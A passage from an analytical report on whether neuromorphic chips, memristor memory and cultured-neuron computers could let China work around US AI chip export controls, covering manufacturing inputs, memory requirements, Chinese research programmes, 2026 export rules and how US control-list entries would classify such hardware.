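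Adding neurons may not make a culture learn more like a person, and none of these experiments tested whether it does. A more telling result would be a culture that learned a harder task from less experience than a well-tuned artificial network and still remembered it the next day.

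## Whether the new hardware escapes the chip supply chain

Even if one of these technologies worked at scale, it would weaken the US controls only if China could build it without what they restrict, above all leading-edge factories and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Liquid networks are software and run on whatever chips a country already has, but neuromorphic chips and living neurons need physical supplies.

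### Who makes the chips

Most neuromorphic chips do not need a leading-edge factory. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (Vogginger, Rostami and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 established systems, 12 of which use processes of 22 nanometres or older. The other three, IBM's NorthPole and Intel's two Loihi chips, fall within the 16/14-nanometre limit that US rules use to define an advanced-node chip. The table shows some of the best-known designs, plus NeuRRAM, a research chip that computes with memristors, which store numbers as electrical resistance. Dashes mark missing details.

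| Chip | Designer | Process | Manufacturer | On-chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Intel | Intel 4 (7-nanometre class) | Intel | 25 MB |
| NorthPole | IBM | 12 nm | GlobalFoundries | 192 MB in the cores, plus a 32 MB buffer |
| SpiNNaker2 | Universities in Dresden and Manchester | 22 nm | GlobalFoundries | 19.8 MB |
| Darwin3 | Zhejiang University, China | 22 nm | GlobalFoundries | About 100 million synapses |
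| Tianjic | Tsinghua University, China | 28 nm | — | 10 million synapses |
| Akida | BrainChip | 28 nm | TSMC | — |
| NeuRRAM | Stanford University and others | 130 nm | — | 3.14 million memristors |

Loihi 2 is the only one of these chips that depends on EUV lithography, which Intel first used in its Intel 4 process, according to AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip*. The newer process is more a convenience than a necessity. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* shows that the original Loihi, made on a 14-nanometre process, had slightly more memory than Loihi 2 in about twice the area.

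Chinese foundries can make chips at 28 and 14 nanometres without EUV machines. SMIC, the largest of them, has also made 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. Judging by process node alone, a Chinese factory could make something close to every chip in the table.

Yet the most common manufacturer in the table is an American company, GlobalFoundries. It abandoned its plans for a 7-nanometre process in 2018, so it has no leading-edge factory. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip of that name, which Chinese researchers designed and GlobalFoundries made with its 22-nanometre FD-SOI process. This process, which few foundries offer, puts a thin insulating layer beneath the transistors. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that depends on FD-SOI more heavily, because it saves power by adjusting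 a voltage underneath the transistors.

A Chinese team that lost access to GlobalFoundries would have to adapt its design to an ordinary manufacturing process in China. That would take time and make the chip somewhat less efficient, but it should be possible for a digital chip such as Darwin3. Analogue chips are harder to move between processes. Yousefzadeh notes that engineers have to redesign them completely for each process, and that their circuits become more sensitive to noise as they shrink.

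A chip also needs design software and other chips around it. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that joins 64 Darwin3 chips. The team designed it using software from three American companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Keysight, along with some tools it wrote itself. Each of IBM's NorthPole cards carries a programmable chip that moves data on and off the card, and each 16-card server has two Intel processors, a terabyte of ordinary memory and fast network adapters. China can buy or make most of these parts more easily than it can obtain an Nvidia accelerator, so they are a weaker point of control.

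### A trillion parameters without HBM

Memory is a bigger problem than the process node. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. The largest of the 170 AI systems in Olin-Ammentorp's survey holds 288 gigabytes, so two accelerators with that much HBM could store the model. NorthPole has no external memory for parameters and holds 192 megabytes per chip, so the same model would need about 2,600 chips.

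The next table shows the same calculation for three designs, counting only the space for parameters and assuming that every chip on a standard 300-millimetre wafer works.

| Chip | Process | Chips needed | Total chip area | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 2,600 | 2.1 square metres | 41 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 25,000 | 2.6 square metres | 40 |
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | 20,000 | 0.6 square metres | 9 |

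Two HBM accelerators might contain 24,000 square millimetres of silicon between them, most of it in the memory stacks. NorthPole would need about 85 times as much. Its memory is SRAM, which chipmakers build in among the arithmetic circuits and which takes six transistors per bit. HBM uses DRAM, which is slower but much denser.

In return, NorthPole needs no HBM, which is under export controls and in short supply. Patel and Singh cite a projection that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. A country that could not buy HBM might accept using much more silicon to do without it.

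The penalty looks less severe when measured in wafers. A big factory might process 40,000 wafers a month, or about 55 an hour, so one copy of the model would use less than an hour of its output. At perhaps $5,000 a wafer, the bare silicon would cost around $200,000, although cards, servers and assembly would add much more.

The older process hardly increases the number of wafers either. SpiNNaker2, made at 22 nanometres, fits about four-fifths as much memory into each square millimetre as NorthPole, made at 12. The comparison is rough because the designs differ in other ways, but it agrees with Olin-Ammentorp's point that SRAM has barely shrunk in recent manufacturing generations. A chip that is mostly SRAM therefore loses less from an old process than one that is mostly arithmetic units. Loihi 2 is denser, but it has only a third as many transistors per square millimetre as AnandTech expected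 from Intel 4.

In practice, the trillion-parameter model would need more than 2,600 NorthPole chips, because their memory must also hold the key-value cache and intermediate results. IBM's system for the 8-billion-parameter Granite model uses 84 cards with a total of 16 gigabytes of memory in their cores, although the parameters take up only 4 gigabytes. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* also estimates that a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI would fit on 440 cards, though IBM did not report running it. Scaled up to a trillion parameters, that estimate gives about 3,700 cards, and the Granite system gives 10,500. Each of IBM's racks holds 288 cards and draws 30 kilowatts, so the model would need 13 to 37 racks and up to 1.1 megawatts.

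Those racks would do far more work than two accelerators. Each NorthPole chip reads its own memory at 13 terabytes per second, so it can go through all 192 megabytes in 15 microseconds. Two accelerators reading at 5 terabytes per second each would need 50 milliseconds to read their 500 gigabytes, over 3,000 times as long. An operator with enough users to keep the racks busy could spread the cost of the extra silicon over a huge number of tokens, but one with few users would be paying for 13 racks to do a job two accelerators could handle.

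Training would need much more memory. Developers commonly store each parameter and two running averages that guide its updates as 32-bit numbers. That takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for the model, not counting the stored outputs that the backward pass needs. Those 12 terabytes would fill 62,500 NorthPole chips, cut from close to a thousand wafers, or 42 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. NorthPole cannot train models, so its chip count is only an estimate for a similar chip designed for training.

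Intel accepts that memory limits its approach. Loihi chips have no external memory, so a bigger network needs more chips, and Intel says the technology's economic viability depends on fitting much more into each chip. Hala Point, with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has about 28 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of what one accelerator can hold in HBM.

The Dresden group's SpiNNaker2 installation has about 35,000 chips in eight racks, with almost 700 gigabytes of on-chip memory. In principle that is enough for a trillion parameters at four bits each, although the same memory also has to hold the programs. A determined government could certainly assemble as many 22-nanometre chips as a university has. Making them work together on one large model would be harder, and Scholze and colleagues say that the software for using the full system is still under development.

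### Cheaper memory and bigger packages

Designers could also attach the ordinary memory used in phones. SpiNNaker2 supports up to 8 gigabytes of it per chip, so 63 chips could hold the trillion-parameter model. But each chip can read its external memory at only 6.4 gigabytes per second, so reading all 8 gigabytes would take 1.25 seconds. Even with every chip reading at once, a user would wait more than a second for each token.

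Scholze and colleagues measured the energy and time that individual neural network layers took on SpiNNaker2 and Nvidia's A100. For a small layer, SpiNNaker2 used 0.064 millijoules and the A100, which was mostly idle, used 1.3. For a large matrix multiplication, SpiNNaker2 used 17 millijoules to the A100's 4.2 and took about 700 times as long. Most of the time in such layers went to moving data to and from external memory. Using ordinary memory therefore avoids the controls on HBM but makes data transfer the bottleneck again.

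Another approach is to make many chips work as one. Signals between separately packaged chips on a circuit board are much slower and use much more energy than signals within a chip. Zhu and colleagues reduced both the delay and the energy use by mounting 64 Darwin3 chips on a single silicon disc 300 millimetres across, with the wiring between them printed on the disc. The system has 6.4 billion synapses and uses about 100 watts. If each parameter took one synapse, a trillion-parameter model would need about 156 of these discs.

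The Darwin3 chips were the easy part, since the factory could make them with high yield in a standard process. The wiring on the disc had to cross the boundaries between the areas that a lithography machine exposes one at a time, and holes through the silicon had to carry power and signals to the back. The disc also warped after heating, so the team could not reliably solder it to a circuit board. Instead, they pressed it against an array of spring-loaded pins to make up for the uneven height. The project shows a Chinese team working around the limits of old processes, but it moves the difficulty from printing small transistors to packaging large assemblies, which a country would have to master in volume.

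Compression could reduce the number of chips some networks need. Darwin3 and Loihi 2 can store one set of weights and reuse it for many connections, which suits image networks that apply the same small filter across a whole picture. Ma and colleagues report that chips without such compression need 6.8 to 200 times as much memory for these networks. The large matrices in a language model contain much less repetition, so compression would reduce the totals above by far less.

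### What memristors could change

Memristors could store far more than SRAM in the same space. In a common type, a thin film sits between two metal contacts, and a voltage pulse thickens or thins a conducting path through the film, which changes its resistance. The film keeps that resistance when the power is off. If one cell can hold 16 distinguishable levels, it can store a four-bit parameter with one transistor, while SRAM needs 24. Factories can add the film among the wiring above the transistors, and some versions use hafnium oxide, a material already common in chipmaking.

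Dense memory of this kind would matter for the controls because it might let an older Chinese factory make chips that hold large models without HBM. The existing research chips use very old processes. *TEXEL* (2024) lists several memristor chips made at 130 or 150 nanometres, and the TEXEL chip itself is made at 180 nanometres and accepts different kinds of memory device in its wiring layers.

Memristor chips are nowhere near dense enough for large models. NeuRRAM has 3.14 million memristors on 159 square millimetres, or about 20,000 per square millimetre. NorthPole's SRAM holds 480,000 four-bit parameters per square millimetre, 24 times as many even if each memristor could store a whole parameter. At that density, a trillion-parameter model would need over 300,000 NeuRRAM chips. Shrinking the design perfectly from 130 to 28 nanometres would fit about 22 times as many cells in the same area,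 which would only about match NorthPole. Most of the chip goes to the circuits that drive and read the cells, and analogue circuits don't shrink that well. NeuRRAM's designers were not trying to maximise storage, so a commercial chip should do better, but nobody has yet shown a memristor chip that can hold a large language model.

The cells also have faults that matter less when a chip stores only ones and zeros. Drift is the gradual change in a cell's conductance, the inverse of its resistance. For phase-change memory, one of the main candidates, engineers often describe it as

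G(t) = G₀ × (t/t₀)^−ν

where G₀ is the conductance measured at time t₀ after writing and ν is about 0.05 for some cells. If t₀ is one second, the conductance falls to 42 per cent of its original value after a year. With 16 levels numbered 0 to 15, a cell written at 15 would read as 14 after only two seconds.

A chip can correct for the average drift by multiplying every reading by the same factor, but some cells drift faster than others. With this correction, a cell with ν = 0.04 would read 19 per cent too high after a year, and one with ν = 0.06 would read 16 per cent too low. Some of these errors cancel when the chip adds thousands of currents. The rest reduce accuracy, so the operator may have to rewrite the cells periodically.

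When the chip writes a value, the same pulse can leave two cells with different conductances. The usual remedy is to read each cell after a pulse and send more pulses until its conductance is close enough to the target. This takes time and uses up some of the cell's limited life.

Depending on the material, a cell may survive anywhere from ten thousand to a billion rewrites. That is ample for storing a finished model. An operator who loaded a new one every week for ten years would write each cell about 520 times, or a few thousand times with the correcting pulses. The key-value cache requires far more writes. A busy server that replaced the cache's contents once a minute would write each cell more than 500,000 times a year. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million would require 1.5 million updates, though a method that accumulates small changes in digital memory, such as the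 one Wu and colleagues simulated, would write to each cell less often.

The most plausible use for memristors is therefore to hold the parameters of a trained model, with SRAM or DRAM for the cache. That would help a country without access to HBM run large models. In IBM's Granite system, however, the parameters occupy only a quarter of the memory, so moving them to memristors would not shrink the machine much.

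### What a dish of neurons needs

Biological computing uses almost nothing from the leading edge of the chip industry. Its main inputs are stem cells, the liquid that feeds them, electrode arrays and ordinary computers.

Stem cells are a poor target for export controls because they multiply, so a country with one good cell line would not need to keep importing it. Many countries, including China, keep banks of them. If the cells doubled once a day, a million of them would become 86 billion, the number of neurons in a human brain, in about 17 days. Researchers would still have to turn them into neurons, which do not divide, and replace the cultures as they died.

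The growth medium is a continuing expense. It contains sugars, salts, vitamins and growth factors, which are proteins that help cells survive or direct how they develop. Manufacturers produce these proteins in engineered bacteria or animal cells. Thermo Fisher in the United States, Merck in Germany and Stemcell Technologies in Canada are large suppliers, and Chinese companies such as Sino Biological also sell growth factors.

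Matrigel, a gel that many laboratories use to support organoids, comes closer to being a bottleneck. The American company Corning extracts it from mouse tumours, and researchers had trouble getting it during the pandemic. Other companies sell similar extracts, and flat cultures can grow on coatings such as laminin, a purified protein. Losing its usual brand could delay a laboratory for months while it adjusted its methods, since cells can respond differently to each product, but would be unlikely to stop the work. A ban on medium or growth factors would also affect cancer research and drug testing, which use the same products.

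Electrode arrays are specialised, but they do not need advanced manufacturing. A neuron's cell body is around 10 micrometres (10,000 nanometres) wide, so there is little reason to make electrodes much smaller. The array in the Pong experiment came from MaxWell Biosystems in Switzerland. It had 26,400 electrodes on a chip made with a 350-nanometre process, which the chip industry adopted in the mid-1990s. Cortical Labs' CL1 uses a simpler array of metal on glass, with 59 electrodes. Few companies sell dense arrays because the market is small, so a ban could cause some difficulty at first, but any country with an old chip factory could make its own.

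The surrounding computers are also ordinary, although they may do about as much arithmetic as the cells. An array like the one in the Pong experiment can record from 1,024 electrodes at once, 20,000 times a second each, which gives about 20 million readings a second. If software does 100 operations on each reading to find the spikes, that comes to about 2 billion operations a second, which any laptop can manage. The previous section estimated that the neurons in such a culture perform between 0.65 and 6.5 billion synaptic operations a second.

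No supplier of these inputs has anything like ASML's hold over chipmaking. A government could restrict finished machines such as the CL1, but a competent laboratory could build a rough equivalent, as the teams in Tianjin and Shenzhen did with MetaBOC. People who can keep neurons alive and active for months are probably scarcer than any of the materials, and China already trains many of them for medical research.

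## What China has built under the controls

Chinese factories could make most neuromorphic chips, and US export controls have given China a strong reason to want them. If such controls push a country towards new kinds of hardware, Chinese work on neuromorphic machines should have sped up after October 2022, and the machines should have begun to replace GPUs for some tasks.

### Scientists who doubt large language models

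Several of China's most senior AI scientists say that large language models alone will not lead to general AI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects their statements. Zhu Songchun, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the Moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks. Xu Bo, who directs the academy's Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming suggest that learning rules borrowed from biology could improve or replace backpropagation. Xu's institute later built the SpikingBrain models.

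These objections mostly concern what language models cannot do, such as understand the physical world or reason about causes. A few of the scientists complain about the computing resources the models use, but none is quoted citing export controls as a reason for trying something else. Western critics such as Gary Marcus and François Chollet, whose access to Nvidia's chips was not restricted, had raised similar objections.

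Some of the criticism is also outdated. Zhu said language models lacked mathematical reasoning, but they have since produced major results in mathematics. Tang Jie, another scientist in the collection, thinks studying the brain could inspire better AI, but he also founded Zhipu (now Z.ai), which builds large language models. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* lists the company among the Chinese laboratories "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals.

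Hannas and colleagues argue that China is pursuing several routes at once, including language models, while American companies bet nearly everything on that one, so China would be better placed if it failed. Their evidence shows that some Chinese researchers doubt language models, but their search could not measure how common those doubts are. They looked for papers that discussed both general AI and language models, found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and picked out 24 as examples of Chinese research on the models' weaknesses.

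### Programmes older than the controls

China's 2017 national AI plan named brain-inspired AI as a path to general AI, five years before the October 2022 controls and before the US penalties on the telecommunications companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. CSET collected 850 Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 on brain-inspired and general AI, and one of its twelve categories was hardware, including neuromorphic chips and memristors. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, so interest was broad before the controls could have had much effect. CSET left out thousands of papers on routine applications, so the collection does not show what share of Chinese AI research is brain-inspired.

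Zhejiang University produced its first Darwin neuromorphic chip in 2015. Tsinghua's Tianjic chip appeared on the cover of *Nature* in 2019, and Darwin Mouse, a machine with 120 million artificial neurons, followed in 2020.

Official support continued after 2022, but language models received more attention. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a plan for general AI that called for research into "brain-like intelligence", including how neurons connect and encode information. Four of the five items in the relevant part of the plan concern large language models, and the fifth covers brain-like intelligence along with robots and other alternatives.

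The difference in funding is even larger. China's main brain research programme, which covers medicine and basic neuroscience as well as brain-inspired computing, started in 2021 with about 5 billion yuan ($0.7 billion). The third round of the state's chip investment fund, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and in 2025 Alibaba alone pledged at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) for cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. Neuromorphic projects also receive money from universities, provinces and private investors, but it would take a great deal to change the comparison.

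### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, counted about 475,000 articles on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023. Roughly 160,000 of them (34 per cent) had authors at Chinese institutions, and 71,000 (15 per cent) had authors at American ones. Chinese researchers also contributed to half of the most-cited tenth. The observatory identified neuromorphic computing and computing with light as fast-growing areas in which Chinese laboratories were very active. *Nature* reported the results in March 2025 under the same headline as CSET's *China research on next-generation computer chips is double the US output* (2025).

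The total covers every kind of chip research, so it does not mean that China produces twice as much neuromorphic work. Nearly four-fifths of the period came before October 2022. Showing that the controls made a difference would require comparing the growth of Chinese neuromorphic research before and after that date with its growth in other countries over the same years, because the field could have grown quickly everywhere as AI did.

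Publication counts are also a poor measure of the chip industry. TSMC and ASML keep much of their most valuable knowledge out of journals because publishing it would help their competitors, while university teams need to publish. China therefore leads in published chip research even though its companies still struggle to match chips that Nvidia sold years ago. The counts are better evidence of how many trained people China could assign to neuromorphic chips if one of the designs succeeded.

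### Darwin Monkey

In August 2025, Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic system with 960 Darwin3 chips in 15 servers. Each chip supports up to 2.35 million spiking neurons, which gives the machine more than 2 billion. It has more than 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts. Intel's Hala Point has about half as many neurons but probably more synapses, at 128 billion.

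Darwin Monkey's name refers to the macaque, whose brain has about 6 billion neurons. The system has a third as many, and around 50 synapses per neuron, compared with at least 1,000 in a human brain. The number of synapses matters more for AI than the number of neurons, because synapses hold the parameters.

Zhejiang University said that the machine had run a brain-inspired version of a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for reasoning, writing and mathematics. DeepSeek's best-known model at the time had 671 billion parameters. At one parameter per synapse, it would have needed almost seven Darwin Monkeys, so the version that ran was probably much smaller. The university also described simulations of animal brains, from a worm's to a first attempt at a macaque's. The announcement did not include the figures needed to compare the machine with a GPU, such as test scores, tokens per second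 and joules per token. Abreu and colleagues published those figures for a much smaller system of 24 Loihi 2 chips, so the evidence for that system is better.

The timing makes it hard to credit the controls for the Darwin3 chip. It was ready in early 2023, and designing a complicated chip usually takes two years or more, so the team must have begun well before the October 2022 controls. The team also relied on an American foundry to make it.

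### Conventional chips from older machines

The companies under the most pressure from the controls have concentrated on making chips that work like Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend series is the best known. SMIC makes recent versions without EUV lithography, which limits how fine a pattern it can print in one exposure. Engineers estimate the smallest half-pitch, half the distance at which lines can repeat, as

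half-pitch = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. SMIC's best machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. With k at 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres, so lines can repeat every 80. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 the same k gives lines every 23 nanometres.

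The finest lines on a 7-nanometre chip repeat roughly every 30 to 40 nanometres. SMIC can still produce them by splitting one pattern into several and printing or etching each part in the gaps left by the others. On a 28-nanometre chip, the finest lines repeat about every 90 nanometres, so a single exposure is enough. This is why older neuromorphic designs are much easier to make.

Each additional step costs money and adds defects. A common approximation for the share of chips that work is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. For a large AI processor of 6 square centimetres, 55 per cent of the chips work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Doubling the defects reduces that to 30 per cent, so the same factory produces little more than half as many working processors.

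Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, from 2025, joins 384 Ascend processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it could perform 300 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for a contemporary Nvidia rack of 72 processors. It also estimated that the Huawei system drew 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack 145, which means Huawei's used about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. This is close to the trade-off that Kumar predicted.

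Other Chinese companies are taking the same route. World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips* names Huawei, Alibaba, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads as the makers of a group of newly certified products, all of which are GPUs or similar processors for conventional AI. China's state planning agency has said it will guide Chinese language models to work better on domestic chips, a policy that favours hardware suited to transformers.

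Chinese laboratories have adapted their models too. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although four Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters. If every parameter were active for every token, that much compute could train a 2-trillion-parameter model on only 1.7 trillion tokens of text, a ninth of the amount in the first section's example. The laboratories get around this limit by activating only a small part of the network for each token. Alibaba plans models of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The chip shortage has made these companies use compute more efficiently, but they still want larger transformers.

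### Moving memory closer

China's chip industry is increasingly placing memory close to processing, as neuromorphic chips do, but in chips that don't use spikes. *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) describes an industry that is moving beyond competition over process nodes to compete on memory, packaging and the links between chips. The Shanghai company Guangyu Xinchen makes processors for edge devices with memory stacked in three dimensions. The company says its TC1000 series has moved beyond testing and into customers' products, according to *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment* (Hsiao, 2026).

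Stacking helps because memory speed depends on the number of connections as well as the speed of each one. A stack of HBM typically has 1,024 data wires, which together carry about 820 gigabytes per second at 6.4 gigabits per second each. If a manufacturer bonded ordinary memory directly to the processor with 50,000 tiny connections, they could carry 6,250 gigabytes per second at only 1 gigabit per second each. China could then get high memory speeds from older manufacturing processes and without imported HBM. But a single layer of memory holds only a few gigabytes, and memory on top of a hot processor loses its contents faster, so the chip has to refresh it more often.

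The controls have encouraged a different kind of hardware here, since the restrictions on HBM make stacked memory more attractive. But the change is modest, because the processors still do ordinary arithmetic and can run existing models.

### The draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI. The most detailed English summary is Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The entries that would require a licence include:

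- the core technology of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten for certain abilities
- certain design technologies for AI chips and memory chips
- methods for connecting and scheduling clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, and for keeping them running when parts fail

The state-run newspaper Global Times reports that the chip entries cover the design of 2.5D and 3D AI chips and of 3D flash memory. A 2.5D chip has several pieces of silicon side by side on a base with very fine wiring, and a 3D chip has them stacked.

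Akin's summary, Global Times' account and the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, as reproduced by IT之家, do not mention brain-inspired chips or in-memory computing by name. But Akin refers to "certain" design technologies, and narrower definitions in the annex might still cover some of these chips. A processor with stacked memory, such as the TC1000, could plausibly fall under the 3D entry.

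The catalogue controls exports, not research funding, so a technology's absence from it does not mean that Beijing has lost interest. ChinaTalk describes the recent additions as mostly technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. The introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) likewise takes the addition of battery technology in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident of its lead. On that reading, officials probably do not yet see neuromorphic chips as a commercial advantage that foreigners are about to take. The chips may also be missing because the draft exempts technology that is already public, and university teams have published much of their work on chips such as Darwin3.

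The list does include stacking chips and running very large clusters, which are ways to get more computing out of processors that are individually behind Nvidia's. Officials apparently think Chinese companies have methods in these areas worth protecting.

The ministry also promised near-automatic licences for companies that send chip designs abroad for manufacture, or that build and run their own computing centres overseas. It expected Chinese companies to keep using foreign factories, but within five weeks new US rules had made this much harder.

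### November and December 2026

The American rules that took effect on 19 November closed two routes, including renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which many Chinese companies had turned to after Washington barred them in 2023 from ordering through overseas affiliates. Even a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly two years within the remote-access rule's limit.

The other route was TSMC, whose 7-nanometre process some Chinese AI chip designers could still use until that week, according to a source quoted in The Standard's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. TSMC could previously check for itself whether a Chinese design fell under the controls, but the rules now presume that affected designs do. TSMC has told those customers that orders at 16 nanometres and below must stop unless they obtain a US licence. More of the demand will therefore fall on SMIC, whose methods are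 slower and less productive.

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the restrictions amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, The Korea Times reports. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia expected acute pressure on companies training large models and building data centres. Companies that only put existing models into their products had noticed little effect.

Chinese companies have so far responded to the controls by buying Chinese versions of the same kind of chip. Until recently, they used domestic chips mainly to run models and preferred Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek is now reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors they expected Chinese laboratories to rely increasingly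 on domestic hardware. Chen called the restrictions "a huge boost" for replacing foreign chips.

TSMC's new guidance leaves an opening for neuromorphic designs. Affected customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that use no HBM and need no advanced packaging. Designs such as Tianjic would fit within those limits, but a wafer-sized assembly such as DarwinWafer would be harder to order because it depends on advanced packaging. A designer who started now would probably not have a finished product before 2028 or 2029, so it is too early to tell whether the November rules will change what China builds.

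## How export rules would treat the new hardware

US rules limit what Chinese designers can order from TSMC, and they also affect which finished chips China can buy and how much computing it can rent abroad. How the rules treat a neuromorphic chip depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP) and on some old entries in the US export control list.

The list classifies advanced chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria for chips with two simpler paragraphs, a and b.

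### How the list scores a chip

The formula for TPP is

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because chipmakers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. The calculation leaves out any speed the chip gains by skipping zeros. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

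The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) gives the thresholds for paragraph a. The table adds those for paragraph b, which covers less powerful chips.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
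| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

The entry's list of covered chips includes GPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and custom chips, so an unusual design does not by itself exempt a chip. But the entry refers to chips with "digital processing units", and an analogue grid of memristors multiplies with voltages and currents. A chip built around such a grid still needs digital circuits, so lawyers could argue about whether the entry covers it.

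The density test counts only the area of logic circuits with nonplanar transistors, which chipmakers adopted at about 16 nanometres. A chip made entirely with a 28-nanometre planar process has no such area, so the formula would divide by zero. The natural reading is that the test does not apply, and the chip is controlled only if its TPP reaches 4,800.

That gap matters little for a single chip. NorthPole achieves about 2 TPP per square millimetre on a 12-nanometre process. At that density, a planar chip would need 2,400 square millimetres to reach the 4,800 TPP threshold, nearly three times the largest area a standard lithography machine can expose at once. An assembly like DarwinWafer, which joins 64 chips on one silicon disc, could reach the threshold if each chip had a TPP of 75 and BIS treated the whole disc as one integrated circuit.

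### Scores for three chips

The next table applies the formula to figures from Nvidia, IBM and Intel. The Loihi 2 figure is the 20 quadrillion operations per second that Intel claimed for Hala Point, divided by the system's 1,152 chips.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 |
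| IBM NorthPole | 200 | 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 17.4 | 8 | 139 | 31 | 4.5 |

The H100 scores more than three times the main threshold. An exporter needs a licence to send one to China and, since November 2026, to Singapore or Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies. A sale to a German company for its own use generally needs no licence.

NorthPole's TPP reaches the lowest threshold in the table, but its density is too low for either paragraph, so it appears to need no licence under 3A090. However, if IBM counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, NorthPole's TPP doubles to 3,200 and its density to 4, which puts it under paragraph b if IBM markets it for data centres.

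Loihi 2 is far below every threshold, and its TPP could be much lower than 139. Intel's lower figure for Hala Point, 380 trillion synapses per second, is about 0.33 trillion per chip. Counting each synapse as a multiplication and an addition on 8-bit numbers gives a TPP of about 5, which is probably closer to what the rule's drafters intended.

BIS could not lower the TPP threshold enough to cover Loihi 2 without also covering millions of phones. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone chip from 2023, does 35 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits gives a TPP of 280.

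Combining many chips does not change the result either. Hala Point as a whole would score 160,000, about as much as ten H100s, but 4A090 covers a computer only if it contains a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds. An older entry for powerful computers, 4A003, scores a machine by its 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Loihi 2 cannot do.

### Older entries for neural computers

Two entries from the 1990s or earlier come much closer to describing neuromorphic hardware. Entry 3A001 includes "neural network integrated circuits", and 4A004 covers "neural computers" along with optical computers. Neither has a performance threshold. BIS (2023) edited the notes to both entries in October 2023. *Classification Details*, an online copy of the list, still showed 4A004 in 2026, with national security among the reasons for control.

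The list does not define a neural network integrated circuit. Taken broadly, the phrase would cover every AI chip, which would have left BIS little need to write 3A090. A narrower reading would cover only chips whose circuits are themselves laid out as a network of neurons, such as TrueNorth and Loihi 2.

The definition of a neural computer is more helpful, as it describes a device that imitates neurons and can change the strength and number of its hardware connections in response to earlier data. Loihi 2 fits well because it can learn on the chip, but NorthPole does not because it only runs trained models. The definition also seems to leave out GPUs, which can train networks but do the learning in software.

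A dish of living neurons also changes its connections in response to earlier signals. A machine such as the CL1 might count because its maker designed it to compute with such neurons, although it would be odd to describe them as imitating neurons.

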